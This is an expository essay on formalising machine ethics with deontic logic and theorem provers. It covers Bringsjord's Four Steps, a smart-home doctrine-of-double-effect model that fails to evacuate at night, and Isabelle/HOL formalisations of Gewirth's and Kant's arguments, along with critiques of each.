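
Even in the preferred version, standard deontic logic combines obligations, which leads to the odd conclusion that the man ought to be both innocent and punished. In the surgery case, it follows that Jones ought to operate without telling the patient. A robot that only checked whether Jones should tell the patient would get the right answer, but a robot that planned for the ideal situation would aim for the wrong situation. Many logicians therefore use dyadic deontic logic, in which an obligation holds relative to a condition.

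### Speed and codes that nobody can state

Bringsjord and colleagues raise two further difficulties. The first is that provers generally take longer in more expressive logics. The intensive-care example needs very little expressive power, but even Asimov's first law needs a logic that can refer to every robot, every human and every possible injury. The second is the number of formulas a prover must handle. The team estimated that a code and its supporting facts would come to no more than about four million formulas, and believed that the provers of 2006 could already handle that many quickly enough.

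Even a few formulas can require a long search. Hyper took over two and a half seconds on a problem with two actions, although some of that may have been start-up time. Horty's logic is decidable, but Lyon and van Berkel point out that the 2005 implementation had no search procedure that was guaranteed to end. It could check a proof that someone had found, but a robot working unsupervised has to find proofs itself.

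Nearly two decades later, Lyon and van Berkel supplied the first such procedure for this kind of logic. It ends with either a proof or a countermodel, and a countermodel would make the "no" answers much more useful. For code O, it could describe a night on which R2 gives the painkiller on time and R1 switches off the life support, so the hospital could see exactly what the code is missing. Lyon and van Berkel also show how to check whether a planned choice complies with a set of obligations, and whether an agent can still meet all of its obligations together.

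Even with this procedure, searching for a proof can take a long time. The logic with several agents is NEXPTIME-complete even without obligations, so in the worst case the time needed grows at least exponentially with the length of the formula. Lyon and van Berkel accept that methods like theirs may not suit decisions that have to be made fast. A hospital could reduce the delay by proving in advance which routine actions are permissible, leaving only unusual ones to be proved when they arise.

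The other difficulty is that the approach works only if people can state the code. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore recommend that nobody deploy robots in life-or-death situations unless ethicists and computer scientists can express the governing principles in clear English or another natural language. In the dilemmas that MedEthEx addressed, doctors could agree about particular patients without being able to say how their duties rank. Under this recommendation, a robot would have to stay out of such decisions until someone could state the ranking.

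### The Four Steps

Bringsjord's group later expanded the proposal into a programme called the Four Steps. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, set it out as follows:

1. People choose an ethical theory and a particular code that falls under it.
2. A theorem prover generates proofs about which actions are ethical.
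3. Engineers build this reasoning into the robot's operating system.
4. They install the system in a physical robot.

They claim that the result is a machine that people can formally verify to always act in accordance with an ethical theory.

The second step uses ShadowProver, which the group introduced in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) for a principle about harmful side effects. Its logic covers what agents believe, intend and ought to do, and ordinary first-order provers make mistakes with such statements. Suppose a nurse believes that the patient in bed nine is allergic to penicillin but doesn't know that this patient is Mrs Hale. A prover that treats "believes" like any other relation will replace "the patient in bed nine" with "Mrs Hale" and wrongly conclude that the nurse believes Mrs Hale is allergic.

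Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) explain in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* how ShadowProver avoids this. It replaces each statement about belief or obligation with a single opaque symbol, so that nothing inside the statement can be swapped, and passes the result to an ordinary prover. If the prover finds no proof, ShadowProver applies its special rules for belief and obligation, adds the results to the premises and tries again. If the rules yield nothing new, it stops without a proof.

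As of 2019, the team had not yet proved that this algorithm is sound and complete. For a robot that needs proofs of permission, unsoundness is the greater danger because it could lead to a false permission. A separate proof checker can guard against that by examining each proof before the robot acts. If the algorithm is incomplete, the robot would only miss some permissions and stop more often than necessary.

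In their simplified calculus, a duty also implies less about what the robot will do than it did in the 2006 example. If a robot believes that it has an obligation under some condition and that the condition holds, the calculus gives it a goal but does not guarantee that the robot achieves it.

### An ethical layer in the operating system

The third step is meant to prevent tampering. In *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015) argue that anyone who steals a robot or finds its ethics inconvenient can remove a safeguard that runs as an ordinary program. They want every plan and every software change to pass through an ethical layer between the robot's higher-level programs and its sensors and motors.

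Such a layer could also find conflicts between programs that look harmless separately. In their demonstration, a hospital adds an empathy module to a care robot. The module obliges the robot to take care of a patient's needs, and the patient is poor. To help him, the robot has to give him money, which it can get only by selling drugs. That is illegal, and the robot's designers have forbidden illegal acts. Each module passes an inspection on its own, but when the team combined all the premises, the theorem prover SNARK found a contradiction.

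The result depends on how they encoded the premises. As printed, the premises describe a robot that breaks the law although it ought not to. Standard deontic logic allows for broken duties, so the premises are consistent. They produce a contradiction only if the facts about the patient and the money also hold in every ideal situation, which Furbach and colleagues ensured with their ranking of outcomes, or if the prohibition becomes a plain statement that the robot does nothing illegal.

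When the layer finds a contradiction, it could reject the new module or look for the smallest change that makes the premises consistent. The smallest change is not always a good one, since deleting the ban on illegal acts is as small a change as deleting the empathy module's obligation. Someone has to make the ethical decision to mark the ban as protected.

In 2015 this was still a design. The group had no access to the operating systems of hospital or military robots, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledged that the layer would need formal verification, which very few people were trained to do.

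### Guarantees and incompatible theories

In *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, by Nallur, Dennis and colleagues (2023), Bringsjord and Govindarajulu argue that formal guarantees are readily available for robots built by the Four Steps, because every action is the conclusion of a proof or argument and a checker only has to match each inference against a list of approved patterns. Their example is a pattern for inferring an obligation to perform an action from a human's command to perform it.

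That pattern is itself a questionable ethical rule. If a visitor orders the robot to switch off a ventilator, the inference matches the pattern and the checker approves it. People reviewing the code are more likely to overlook the rule when it is listed among the inference patterns instead of the premises. Dennis, who co-wrote the paper, adds that people can make mistakes when they describe the consequences of actions to such a system, even if its reasoning is correct.

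The co-authors also disagree about a larger claim, that artificial moral agents already exist. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu present this as a theorem. Nallur and Dennis accept that it follows from their co-authors' definitions of "agent", "moral agent" and "free will", but they doubt that those definitions capture what most writers mean by an artificial moral agent.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu also concede that, as far as they can tell after long efforts to formalise them, the main ethical theories are "pairwise inconsistent". A robot therefore cannot adopt two of them and act on whatever they jointly entail. The 2006 suggestion of using one theory for painkillers and another for mercy killing works only if no action falls under both, and a large dose of morphine for a dying patient might fall under both. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu say their solution is not yet developed enough to recommend.

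Their work with Giancola had already moved away from classical proof. It deals with robots that receive conflicting reports, and it requires a reasoner that can withdraw conclusions and, when necessary, keep working despite a contradiction. In such a system, a permission holds only until a stronger argument defeats it. A robot could have valid permission when it starts to wean a patient off life support and lose that permission halfway through, so its designers would also have to decide what it should do then.

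## The smart home that would not evacuate: correct reasoning from a faulty model

Bringsjord's group introduced ShadowProver to automate the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the doctrine can allow someone to cause a serious harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, but not as a means to that end. A doctor may give a dying patient enough morphine to relieve her pain, knowing it could shorten her life, but may not kill her to end the pain.

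Dennis, Fisher and their colleagues gave another formal version of the doctrine to a program that controls a smart home. When they modelled a fire at night, the program applied the doctrine correctly and did not evacuate the house.

### Clauses for a theorem prover

In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord allow an agent to perform an action on five conditions:

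1. The action is not forbidden in itself.
2. Its net benefit exceeds a fixed threshold.
3. The agent intends good effects and no bad ones.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
5. If there are bad effects, the agent would rather the situation were different, so that it did not have to act.

They wrote the first four in the deontic cognitive event calculus, ShadowProver's logic for belief, intention, duty and how events change the world over time. They left the fifth for later because it requires reasoning about how things might have been different, which is hard to automate.

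The fourth condition needs a definition of "means". To test whether a bad effect is a means to a good one, they delete every statement that mentions the people or objects involved in the bad effect. If the good effect no longer happens, the bad effect was a means to it.

They tried this on two cases that psychologists had used in experiments. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for two people. In the first case, the agent can switch it to a side track, where it will kill a third person. If every statement about that person is removed, the trolley still leaves the main track, so his death is a side effect. In the second case, the agent can stop the trolley only by pushing the third person in front of it. Without him, nothing stops the trolley, so his death is a means. Switching the trolley met all four conditions, but pushing the person failed the fourth.

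| | Formulas | Simulation without the action | Simulation with the action | Checking the fourth condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 39 | 0.591 s | 1.116 s | 0.49 s |
| Push | 38 | 0.602 s | 0.801 s | 0.055 s |

Checking the conditions on prohibition and intention took another 0.57 seconds for both cases together. These times are short, but the modeled world contains only one trolley, two tracks and three people. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also supplied the premise that the agent ought to save the two people, and the prover derived the agent's intention from that premise.

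Two machines can do the same thing and get different verdicts if their intentions differ. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill them, so only the other car complies with the doctrine. A checker therefore needs access to a system's intentions and cannot judge it from its inputs and outputs alone.

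The condition on bad intentions holds when the prover finds no proof that the agent intends a bad effect. An incomplete prover that misses such a proof lets the action through, whereas missing a proof of permission only makes a hospital robot stop unnecessarily. A proof checker cannot catch this mistake, since there is no proof to check. As printed, the formula for the first condition also has one negation too many, so an action would fail if there were a proof that it is permissible.

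The group later found that the fourth condition forbade self-sacrifice, which most people admire, because a robot that throws itself in front of the trolley uses its own destruction as a means. Govindarajulu and colleagues describe an amended version with an exception for harm that the agent knows will fall only on itself.

### Causes and mechanisms

The smart home used a version of the doctrine that goes back to Martin Mose Bentzen, who formalised it in terms of actions, causes, intentions and utilities and applied it to a dilemma from Winfield's robot experiments. It became part of HERA, a software library described in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017). HERA can judge a situation by several principles, including utilitarianism and double effect, so a robot can pause and ask a person when the principles give different verdicts. In *Verifiable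 Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021), Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues rebuilt HERA as Juno, using the same agent software they had used to model check the aircraft.

A HERA model lists the available actions and their possible consequences, and Juno adds background facts such as whether there is a fire. Each consequence has a mechanism, a formula that determines when it is true. Actions and consequences have utilities, positive for good ones and negative for bad ones.

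To decide what causes what, HERA uses but-for causation. One thing is a but-for cause of another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. The program tests this as follows:

1. It confirms that *x* and *y* are both true.
2. It sets *x* to false. If *x* is a consequence, it also removes the mechanism for *x*, so that nothing can make *x* true again.
3. It recalculates everything that depends on *x*. If *y* is now false, *x* was a but-for cause of *y*.

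### A fire at night

Dennis and Fisher published a simplified version of the smart-home model. It has two actions, turning on the lights and attempting an evacuation, and these mechanisms:

```
lights_on          := turn_lights_on
people_can_see     := lights_on or daylight
people_leave_house := evacuation_attempt and people_can_see
people_are_safe    := people_leave_house or not danger_in_house
```

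The printed model has no mechanism for `danger_in_house`, but Dennis's slides for a 2021 talk had included one in which a fire causes danger. Having the lights on has utility −1, because it uses resources, and people being safe has utility 10. The model gives no other utilities, so the calculations below treat the rest as zero.

With a fire and no daylight, the house has four options:

| Option | People can see | People leave | People are safe | Total utility |
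|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do neither | No | No | No | 0 |
| Turn on the lights | Yes | No | No | −1 |
| Attempt an evacuation | No | No | No | 0 |
| Do both | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |

A utilitarian program would do both. A program that follows double effect also has to check how the good result comes about. Suppose the house does both. To apply the but-for test to the lights, we set `lights_on` to false and remove its mechanism. There is no daylight, so people cannot see, do not leave the burning house, and are not safe. The lights being on is therefore a but-for cause of people being safe.

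The lights have negative utility and safety has positive utility, so the program counts a bad consequence as a means to a good one and rejects the option. Raising the utility of safety to a million would make no difference, because the condition on means does not weigh benefits against harms.

None of the other options has a positive total, so they fail too. When Juno finds no permissible action, it does nothing by default, even though doing nothing has not been judged permissible under the doctrine. Lindner and colleagues' version of the doctrine cannot be applied to refraining, because in their models refraining has no direct consequences to judge. The program never compares the downside of the lights with what will happen to the people inside.

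### The five conditions by hand

Dennis and Fisher print five conditions for a permissible action and blame the failure on the fourth. Checking all five against the printed model gives a different picture. If doing both actions intends whatever each action intends separately, the house intends the lights to be on and people to leave:

| Condition | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The action is not bad in itself | 0 | Holds |
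| 2. No intended consequence is bad | Lights on −1, people leaving 0 | Fails |
| 3. Some intended consequence is good | Lights on −1, people leaving 0 | Fails |
| 4. No bad consequence causes a good one | Lights on −1, people safe 10 | Fails |
| 5. The total utility is positive | 9 | Holds |

The formula for the second condition also differs from its wording, which requires the utility of an intended consequence to be at least zero, while the formula requires it to be above zero. Under the formula, even intending that people leave the house fails the condition, because leaving has utility 0. The printed formula for the fourth condition is also stricter than the table suggests, since it forbids a bad consequence from causing a neutral one.

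Lindner and colleagues' original definition is looser on both points. It allows intended consequences with utility 0, and it forbids only bad causes of good effects. The smart home still fails the same three conditions under this definition, because the intended lighting has utility −1 and neither intended consequence is good.

The missing element is probably the intention to keep people safe, which the printed model never lists. In the 2021 paper, Dennis and colleagues found that users had trouble specifying the goal of each action, so Juno derives the goals for one of its other ethical theories. A goal of the whole house counts as an action's goal if the action causes it, and in the published example the house's only goal is safety. If the double-effect program did the same, the only intended effect of doing both actions would be that people are safe. The second and third conditions would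 then hold, and only the fourth would fail, as Dennis and Fisher report.

Dennis's earlier explanation, in the 2021 slides, was different. The slides also assign −1 to people leaving the house, and their summary of the doctrine requires a positive balance and forbids intending bad consequences, but doesn't forbid bad means. *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) repeats this account. If leaving is both bad and the intended result of an evacuation, the house will refuse to evacuate even in daylight. The Juno paper avoids that problem by setting the value of leaving to zero during a fire, but this doesn't solve the problem with the lights.

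### Moving the cost

Dennis and Fisher report that the team could not agree on how to fix the model. They now lean towards treating the consumption of resources as a further consequence of the lights being on:

```
electricity_consumed := lights_on
```

The repair moves the −1 to `electricity_consumed` and makes `lights_on` neutral. Setting `electricity_consumed` to false to test the repair leaves the lights on, because the test changes only that variable and its effects. People can still see, leave and reach safety, so the consumption is not a but-for cause of their safety. It is a side effect, so the fourth condition holds, and the total is still 9.

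This is not enough in the model as printed. Both intended consequences now have utility 0, so the third condition still fails until someone adds safety to the intentions. The second condition's formula also has to be changed to match its wording. With those changes, the house evacuates.

The 2021 paper had already put the cost on `electricity_consumed` in one of its examples. But the repair works only because of where the modeller puts the electricity in the chain:

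| Where the −1 is | Result, if safety is intended |
|---|---|
| On the action of turning on the lights | Forbidden by condition 1 |
| On the lights being on | Forbidden by condition 4 |
| On electricity use, as an effect of the lights being on | Permitted |
| On electricity use, as a cause of the lights being on | Forbidden by condition 4 |

The last row arguably describes the physics best, since a lamp gives light because current flows through it. An engineer who knew how lamps work could model the house accurately and stop it from evacuating.

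The repair can also permit acts that the doctrine should forbid. In one of Lindner and colleagues' examples, a care robot falsely tells an elderly man, Mr Smith, that it will go to the junkyard if he does not exercise. The lie motivates him to exercise, and the exercise makes him healthy. His false belief has utility −1 and his health has utility 5. The false belief is a but-for cause of his health, so double effect forbids the lie. The chain has the same form as the one in the smart home, where a small harm leads through two neutral steps to a large benefit.

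The same repair, applied to the robot's lie to Mr Smith, makes the false belief neutral and adds a further consequence, "Mr Smith is deceived", with utility −1. Being deceived is then no longer a cause of his health, so the robot may lie to him. Most people would welcome the change to the smart home and reject this one. The but-for test cannot distinguish them, so the modeller has to know which verdict is right before deciding which consequence gets the negative utility.

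A better diagnosis is that using a lamp should never have counted as a harm. The doctrine traditionally concerns grave harms such as killing someone, and nobody needs a special justification for using electricity as a means. The formal version replaces "grave harm" with "negative utility", so a rule meant for grave harms also applies to using a lamp. Ignoring negative utilities smaller than some threshold would prevent this, but someone would have to decide whether lying falls above or below it. If Mr Smith's false belief and the lamp both have utility −1, no threshold can separate them.

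Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's version would also count the smart home's lit lamp as a means, because deleting every statement about the lamp leaves people in the dark. Moving the cost from the lamp to the electricity might not help, because their test chooses which statements to delete by the objects they mention. If the modeller writes the cost as "electricity used by the lamp", the test deletes that statement too, and the cost is still a means. If the modeller writes "electricity used" with no mention of the lamp, the cost can become a side effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that their definition becomes less intuitive when two effects involve the same object.

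### Ethical by construction

Dennis and Fisher offer the smart home as a counterexample to the view that a system is correct by construction once the people concerned have approved its values. A family could agree with every line of the home's doctrine: lights cost a little, safety matters much more, and people need to see in order to leave. The reasoner applied that doctrine without error, but the house still did the wrong thing.

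They add that many people would have missed the problem, particularly those not trained to work out the consequences of a formal model. The team also missed it, because they had not fully understood the doctrine's conditions. Their explanation of the failure changed between 2023 and 2024. One case from one program cannot show how often approval fails, but it does refute the claim that approval plus correct inference guarantees the intended behaviour.

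Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's robots raise the same issue, because a robot that acts only on proofs may seem to need no validation. In the joint paper by Nallur and colleagues, Dennis calls this impression "ethical by construction" and argues against it, again using the smart home as her example. She suggests that the developers make clear either that the house does not intend to consume resources or that consuming them is not harmful. The first suggestion works only if the model separates consumption from the lights being on. If the lights being on still has a value of −1, it remains a bad means to safety whatever the house intends.

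Bringsjord and Govindarajulu have serious grounds for their confidence. They point out that a checker can examine every inference. They also argue that ethical principles are declarative statements, which a machine has to apply to local facts that are not in any past data. For example, "Premeditated murder is wrong" applies to a killing only once someone has established that it was premeditated. They conclude that explicit logic is indispensable and that machine learning alone cannot automate ethics.

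Bringsjord and Govindarajulu illustrate their approach with a freight yard run by robots. A runaway train is about to smash five robots, and another robot can throw a switch that sends the train towards only one. The robot follows the doctrine of double effect and throws the switch. They see no reason apart from money and talent why governments should not require such systems.

But suppose a maintenance engineer adds that moving the track switch causes wear, and gives "the switch has moved" a utility of −0.01. Since moving the switch is how the robot diverts the train, it would now be using a bad means to a good end. The robot can prove that throwing the switch violates the doctrine, and a checker will confirm every step of the proof. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone, and the train destroys five robots. The guarantee that Bringsjord and Govindarajulu describe would catch a corrupted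 prover or a missing step, but it doesn't cover the engineer's number, because that is a premise of the proof.

The disagreement is narrower than the phrase suggests. In their joint paper, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and their two co-authors agree that most current systems whose decisions have ethical impact should use formal ethical reasoning. They also agree that testing, consulting the people affected and monitoring systems after deployment are currently essential, because it is often hard to tell when a principle applies in a concrete situation. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu therefore accept validation in practice, although their account of the robots emphasizes proof.

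### Asking the house what it would do

Dennis and Fisher's remedy is a scenario check like the one for the aircraft's landing sites. For the smart home, they tried to verify that the house always evacuates when there is a fire, whatever the time of day and the other background facts. The printed model depends on two such facts, fire and daylight, so there are four combinations to check. If safety is the intended consequence, the house evacuates in a daytime fire because it doesn't need the lights, so a developer who tested it only at noon would find nothing wrong. Checking all four combinations shows that the house fails to evacuate when there is a fire at night.

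The fault also affects the house on an ordinary evening. In Dennis's slides, being able to see has a utility of 2 in some contexts. Even then, if turning on the lights has negative utility, the house is not permitted to do it, because a bad consequence would cause a good one. Someone who had written down the requirement "turn on the lights when people are awake after dark" would have found the fault without thinking of a fire.

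Such checks are also useful after installation. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system that learns its users' preferences could rerun a standard set of scenarios after each change and warn people if the results look wrong. For example, a family might increase the cost of electricity from 1 to 12 after an expensive winter. Even in the repaired model, evacuating at night would then have a total utility of −2 and fail the fifth condition. The system would detect this when it reran the scenarios and warn the family before there was a fire.

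For the 2021 version of Juno, Dennis and colleagues proved that if the house believes there is a fire, it eventually evacuates, but only for programs that followed utilitarian and Kantian theories, not for double effect. As written in the language of their model checker, the property requires only that the house attempt an evacuation. A house that sounded the alarm but left the lights off would satisfy it, even though nobody could see the way out. A stronger property would require that people leave, but whether they do depends on mechanisms in the model, such as the one that turns an attempt into an exit.

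A house can pass the stronger check for the wrong reason. Suppose one command turns on two lamps, in the hall and on the landing, and each has utility −1. If either lamp were off, people could still see by the other, so neither lamp is a but-for cause of their safety and the fourth condition holds. The total utility is 8, and the house evacuates. If the landing bulb burns out and the program's model is updated to include this, the hall lamp becomes a but-for cause again and the house does not evacuate. Lindner and colleagues mention more elaborate definitions of causation that can treat a combination of events as a cause. Such a definition could count the two lamps together as the means, and the house would then not evacuate in either case.

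Other faults come from what the model leaves out. Under the first mechanism, the lights come on whenever the house turns them on, so the model cannot represent a fire that has burned through the wiring. Under the second, people can see whenever the lights are on, which may be false in thick smoke. A model checker could confirm that the repaired house evacuates the family in every situation the model can describe, but in a real fire they might still be unable to see the way out.

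## Moral theories in a proof assistant: Gewirth and Kant

The smart home applied its doctrine correctly, but its developers had not worked out what their formulas implied about a lamp. A proof assistant helps people work out such implications. The user writes definitions and premises, states a theorem and builds a proof with the computer's help. Researchers have used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to formalise two theories from moral philosophy: Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent has a right to freedom and well-being, and Immanuel Kant's test of universal law.

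### What the kernel guarantees

Lawrence Paulson designed Isabelle as a framework in which users can install different logics. The most widely used version, Isabelle/HOL, uses classical higher-order logic (HOL). Moral theories often need statements about all properties and all purposes, which users can express in HOL but not in first-order logic.

Isabelle keeps proved theorems in a protected data type, and only a small part of the program, the kernel, can create them. The kernel applies basic inference rules to axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. Isabelle's search procedures are much larger, but the kernel has to check every step they find. A bug in a search procedure can therefore prevent Isabelle from finding a proof, but it cannot make Isabelle accept a wrong one.

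Two tools, Sledgehammer and Nitpick, do much of the searching. Sledgehammer passes a problem to several outside theorem provers. When one of them reports a proof, Isabelle tries to rebuild it through the kernel, so nobody has to trust the outside prover. In *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL*, Benzmüller (2025) tried this on 38 true statements about a simple modal logic. With the best of three encodings, Sledgehammer found proofs of 36, but Isabelle's trusted methods failed to rebuild two of them. A careful user would treat those two statements as unproved. Nitpick looks for countermodels. It examines only finite ones, so its failure to find a countermodel doesn't prove that none exists.

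Users still have to trust the kernel, the compiler and the computer. They also have to trust their own axioms, because the kernel accepts any axiom they declare. Because Isabelle lets them define their own symbols, a formula can look familiar but mean something else.

### Writing "ought" in higher-order logic

HOL has no operator for obligation, and writing a new prover for each deontic logic takes a lot of expert labour. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) describes LogiKEy, a method that defines the deontic logic inside HOL so that people can use existing provers and countermodel finders without modifying them.

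The method treats a sentence as a function from possible worlds to true or false. "The robot gives Mrs Hale ibuprofen" is true in the worlds where the robot does so and false in the others. If R(w, v) means that world v is ideal from the standpoint of world w, standard deontic logic needs only a few definitions such as these, where `λw.` marks a function that takes a world w:

```
not φ    :=  λw. ¬ φ(w)
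O φ      :=  λw. ∀v. R(w, v) → φ(v)
valid φ  :=  ∀w. φ(w)
```

It also needs the postulate that every world has at least one ideal world. The axiom that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden then becomes a theorem. If the robot both ought and ought not to give Mrs Hale the drug, then it gives her the drug in every ideal world and in none of them. This is possible only if there are no ideal worlds, which the postulate rules out.

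LogiKEy has three layers: the logic, the ethical or legal theory written in it, and the application. If the theory gives strange results, the user can change the logic. Benzmüller's group had already used such embeddings in metaphysics, where the prover Leo-II found a previously unnoticed inconsistency in Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God.

### Duties that depend on a condition

Chisholm's paradox, which made the rules about Jones's surgery contradictory, also turns up in data protection. Benzmüller and colleagues combine two rules from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation with a company's agreement with its customer:

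1. The company ought to process personal data lawfully.
2. If it has processed data unlawfully, it ought to erase them.
3. If it processes data lawfully, it ought to keep them.
4. It has processed Peter's data unlawfully.

They first wrote these in standard deontic logic. Isabelle proved a contradiction within milliseconds and also proved that someone ought to kill Mary, the other person in the example.

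Dyadic deontic logic avoids this. Its formula O(φ | σ) means that φ ought to be the case given σ. In Lennart Åqvist's version, the formula is true if φ holds in all the best worlds among those where σ holds. Rule 2 is then about the best of the unlawful worlds and rule 3 about the best of the lawful ones, so they cannot conflict. Nitpick found a model of all four statements and a countermodel to the claim about Mary.

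A company deciding what to do with Peter's data needs more than consistency. In the first version, the team asked whether the company ought to erase the data, but the printed test of the dyadic version omits this question. Under Åqvist's axioms, the unconditional answer is that the company ought to keep the data, because in the best worlds overall it processes them lawfully and keeps them. To get the right answer, someone has to ask what the company ought to do *given that it has processed the data unlawfully*.

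José Carmo and Andrew Jones's version of dyadic deontic logic handles this more directly. A function called *ob* determines what ought to be the case in each context, where a context is a set of worlds. Each world w also has two sets of alternatives: av(w), the worlds that are still open, and the larger set pv(w), which includes worlds that were possible in principle. From these come two kinds of unconditional obligation:

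- φ is an *actual* obligation if *ob* requires it in the context av(w) and φ is false somewhere in av(w).
- φ is an *ideal* obligation if *ob* requires it in the context pv(w) and φ is false somewhere in pv(w).

The second half of each definition rules out a duty to do something inevitable. Since the company cannot undo the unlawful processing, av(w) contains only worlds where it happened, while pv(w) also contains worlds where the company obeyed the law. Ideally, then, the company ought to process Peter's data lawfully, but its actual duty is to erase them. The two obligations do not contradict each other because they concern different sets of worlds. A person still has to tell the program which worlds remain open. Benzmüller and colleagues also note a limitation of this logic that Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen pointed out.

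### Gewirth's argument for a right to freedom

Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must, to avoid contradicting themselves, accept that all agents have certain rights. He called this the Principle of Generic Consistency. Philosophers have disputed the argument for decades. In outline, it runs:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose, so I am an agent.
2. I regard my purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
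4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I therefore have a claim right to them.
6. Every agent therefore has a claim right to freedom and well-being.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, formalised Gewirth's argument in Carmo and Jones's logic. They added quantifiers and the philosopher David Kaplan's treatment of words like "I", which refer to different people in different contexts. They defined a claim right through other people's duties, so that a person has a claim right to freedom if, ideally, others ought not to interfere with it.

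The work exposed gaps in the argument as Gewirth had stated it, and they filled these with further premises:

- *Goodness.* If something is possible, it ought to be the case given that it is necessarily good for the agent.
- *Ability.* If something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible. Gewirth had relied on Kant's weaker principle that "ought" implies "can".
- *Interference.* Someone interferes with a state of affairs if and only if that state of affairs is not actually possible.

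Nitpick found a model of all the premises with one context, one individual and two worlds, so the premises are consistent. Isabelle can check the whole proof on a laptop in under a second.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion must now reject one of the premises. The interference premise is an obvious candidate, because it implies that if an incurable illness makes someone's well-being impossible, somebody is interfering with it. Critics of Gewirth often object that my needing something does not give anyone else a duty. The goodness premise is close to the centre of this dispute, because it links what is good for one person directly to what ought to be the case, without stating whose duty it is.

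The goodness premise is also far stronger than it sounds. As printed, it applies to every state of affairs φ and every individual *a*:

possible(φ) → O(φ | φ is good for *a* in every context)

In Carmo and Jones's logic, a conditional obligation is true only if some world satisfies both the condition and the obligation. If the condition can never be true, the conditional obligation is false, whereas an ordinary "if" statement would be true. The premise, which seems to be about good things only, therefore holds only if everything possible is good for everyone. Another premise is that people may lack freedom and well-being, so the two premises together imply that lacking them is good for everyone.

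The published proof depends on this. The step showing that the agent has some good purpose uses the goodness premise and the relevant condition of the logic instead of step 2. The proof never uses the fact that the agent acts for a purpose, so the same steps would give the right to a stone if the individuals included stones. They would also prove that everyone has a claim right to *lack* freedom and well-being. András Kornai proposed in 2014 that Gewirth's principle could keep an artificial general intelligence within safe bounds. Such a system, reasoning from these premises, could conclude that it ought not to stop someone from losing their freedom.

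The argument can probably be repaired by turning the goodness premise into an ordinary implication: if something is possible and necessarily good for someone, it ought to be the case. The premise then no longer implies that everything possible is good, and the proof has to use the agent's purposes. The existing premise that an agent is an agent in every context seems to be enough to complete the proof. Someone would need to run the new version in Isabelle to be sure.

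### Kant's universal law as an axiom

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, used the same logic for Kant's Formula of Universal Law, which allows people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. Hooker and Kim had derived a similar test, but without a deductive system that a prover could use. Singh added the formula to Carmo and Jones's logic as an axiom, in about 100 lines of Isabelle code.

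Kant called such a principle a maxim. Singh represents it as a circumstance C, an act A and a goal G, such as "when I am short of cash, I will falsely promise to repay a loan, to get easy money". The main definitions are:

- A person *wills* the maxim if they do A in every world where C holds.
- The maxim is *effective* if G comes about exactly when the person wills it.
- It is *not universalisable* if it is not effective when everyone wills it.

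The axiom prohibits every well-formed maxim that is not universalisable. It prohibits false promises, for example, because if everyone made them, lenders would stop lending and the promises would no longer bring in money. Singh takes this reading of universalisability from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. An older reading prohibits only acts that become impossible when everyone does them. It can rule out false promises but not killing, which remains possible however many people do it.

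Singh used Nitpick to confirm that the formula does not follow from the base logic and that adding it leaves the logic consistent. Her first version was inconsistent because it also covered maxims like "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast". She therefore limited the axiom to *well-formed* maxims, whose circumstances do not contain the act or the goal.

She then tested the system against eight properties that philosophers would expect of Kantian ethics, such as that obligations never contradict each other and that the system can prohibit both false promises and violence. It passed all eight tests, while an earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passed two and the base logic alone passed none. Singh had used the tests while developing the system, so its results are weak evidence of how it would do on new ones.

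She also applied it to two well-known problems. The first is why Kant's ban on lying does not ban jokes, and the second is whether you may lie to a murderer who comes to the door looking for his victim. Both needed facts about people, which Singh supplied by hand:

| Case | Facts supplied | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | A lie works only if someone believes it. If everyone lies about something, nobody believes it. | Prohibited |
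| Joking | A joke works even if nobody believes it. | Permissible |
| Lying to the murderer | He will believe you. People do not believe what they think is a lie. If everyone follows a maxim, people expect others to follow it. | Permissible |

These verdicts agree with Korsgaard's, but the printed proofs reach them by different reasoning. Isabelle code lists the assumptions each step uses. The proof about lying uses the structure of the maxim, its well-formedness and the assumption that its circumstances hold. It does not use the definition of a lie or the fact about trust, so it would also prohibit a well-formed maxim of fetching a doctor for someone in pain.

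The cause is the definition of "well-formed", which requires "if C then A" and "if C then G" to be false in every world. Singh wanted to exclude maxims whose circumstances already contain the act, but in classical logic an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. A maxim therefore counts as well-formed only if, in every possible world, its circumstances hold and the agent does not perform the act. It is then never true that everyone wills the maxim, so the claim that it stops working when everyone wills it is automatically true, and every well-formed maxim fails the test.

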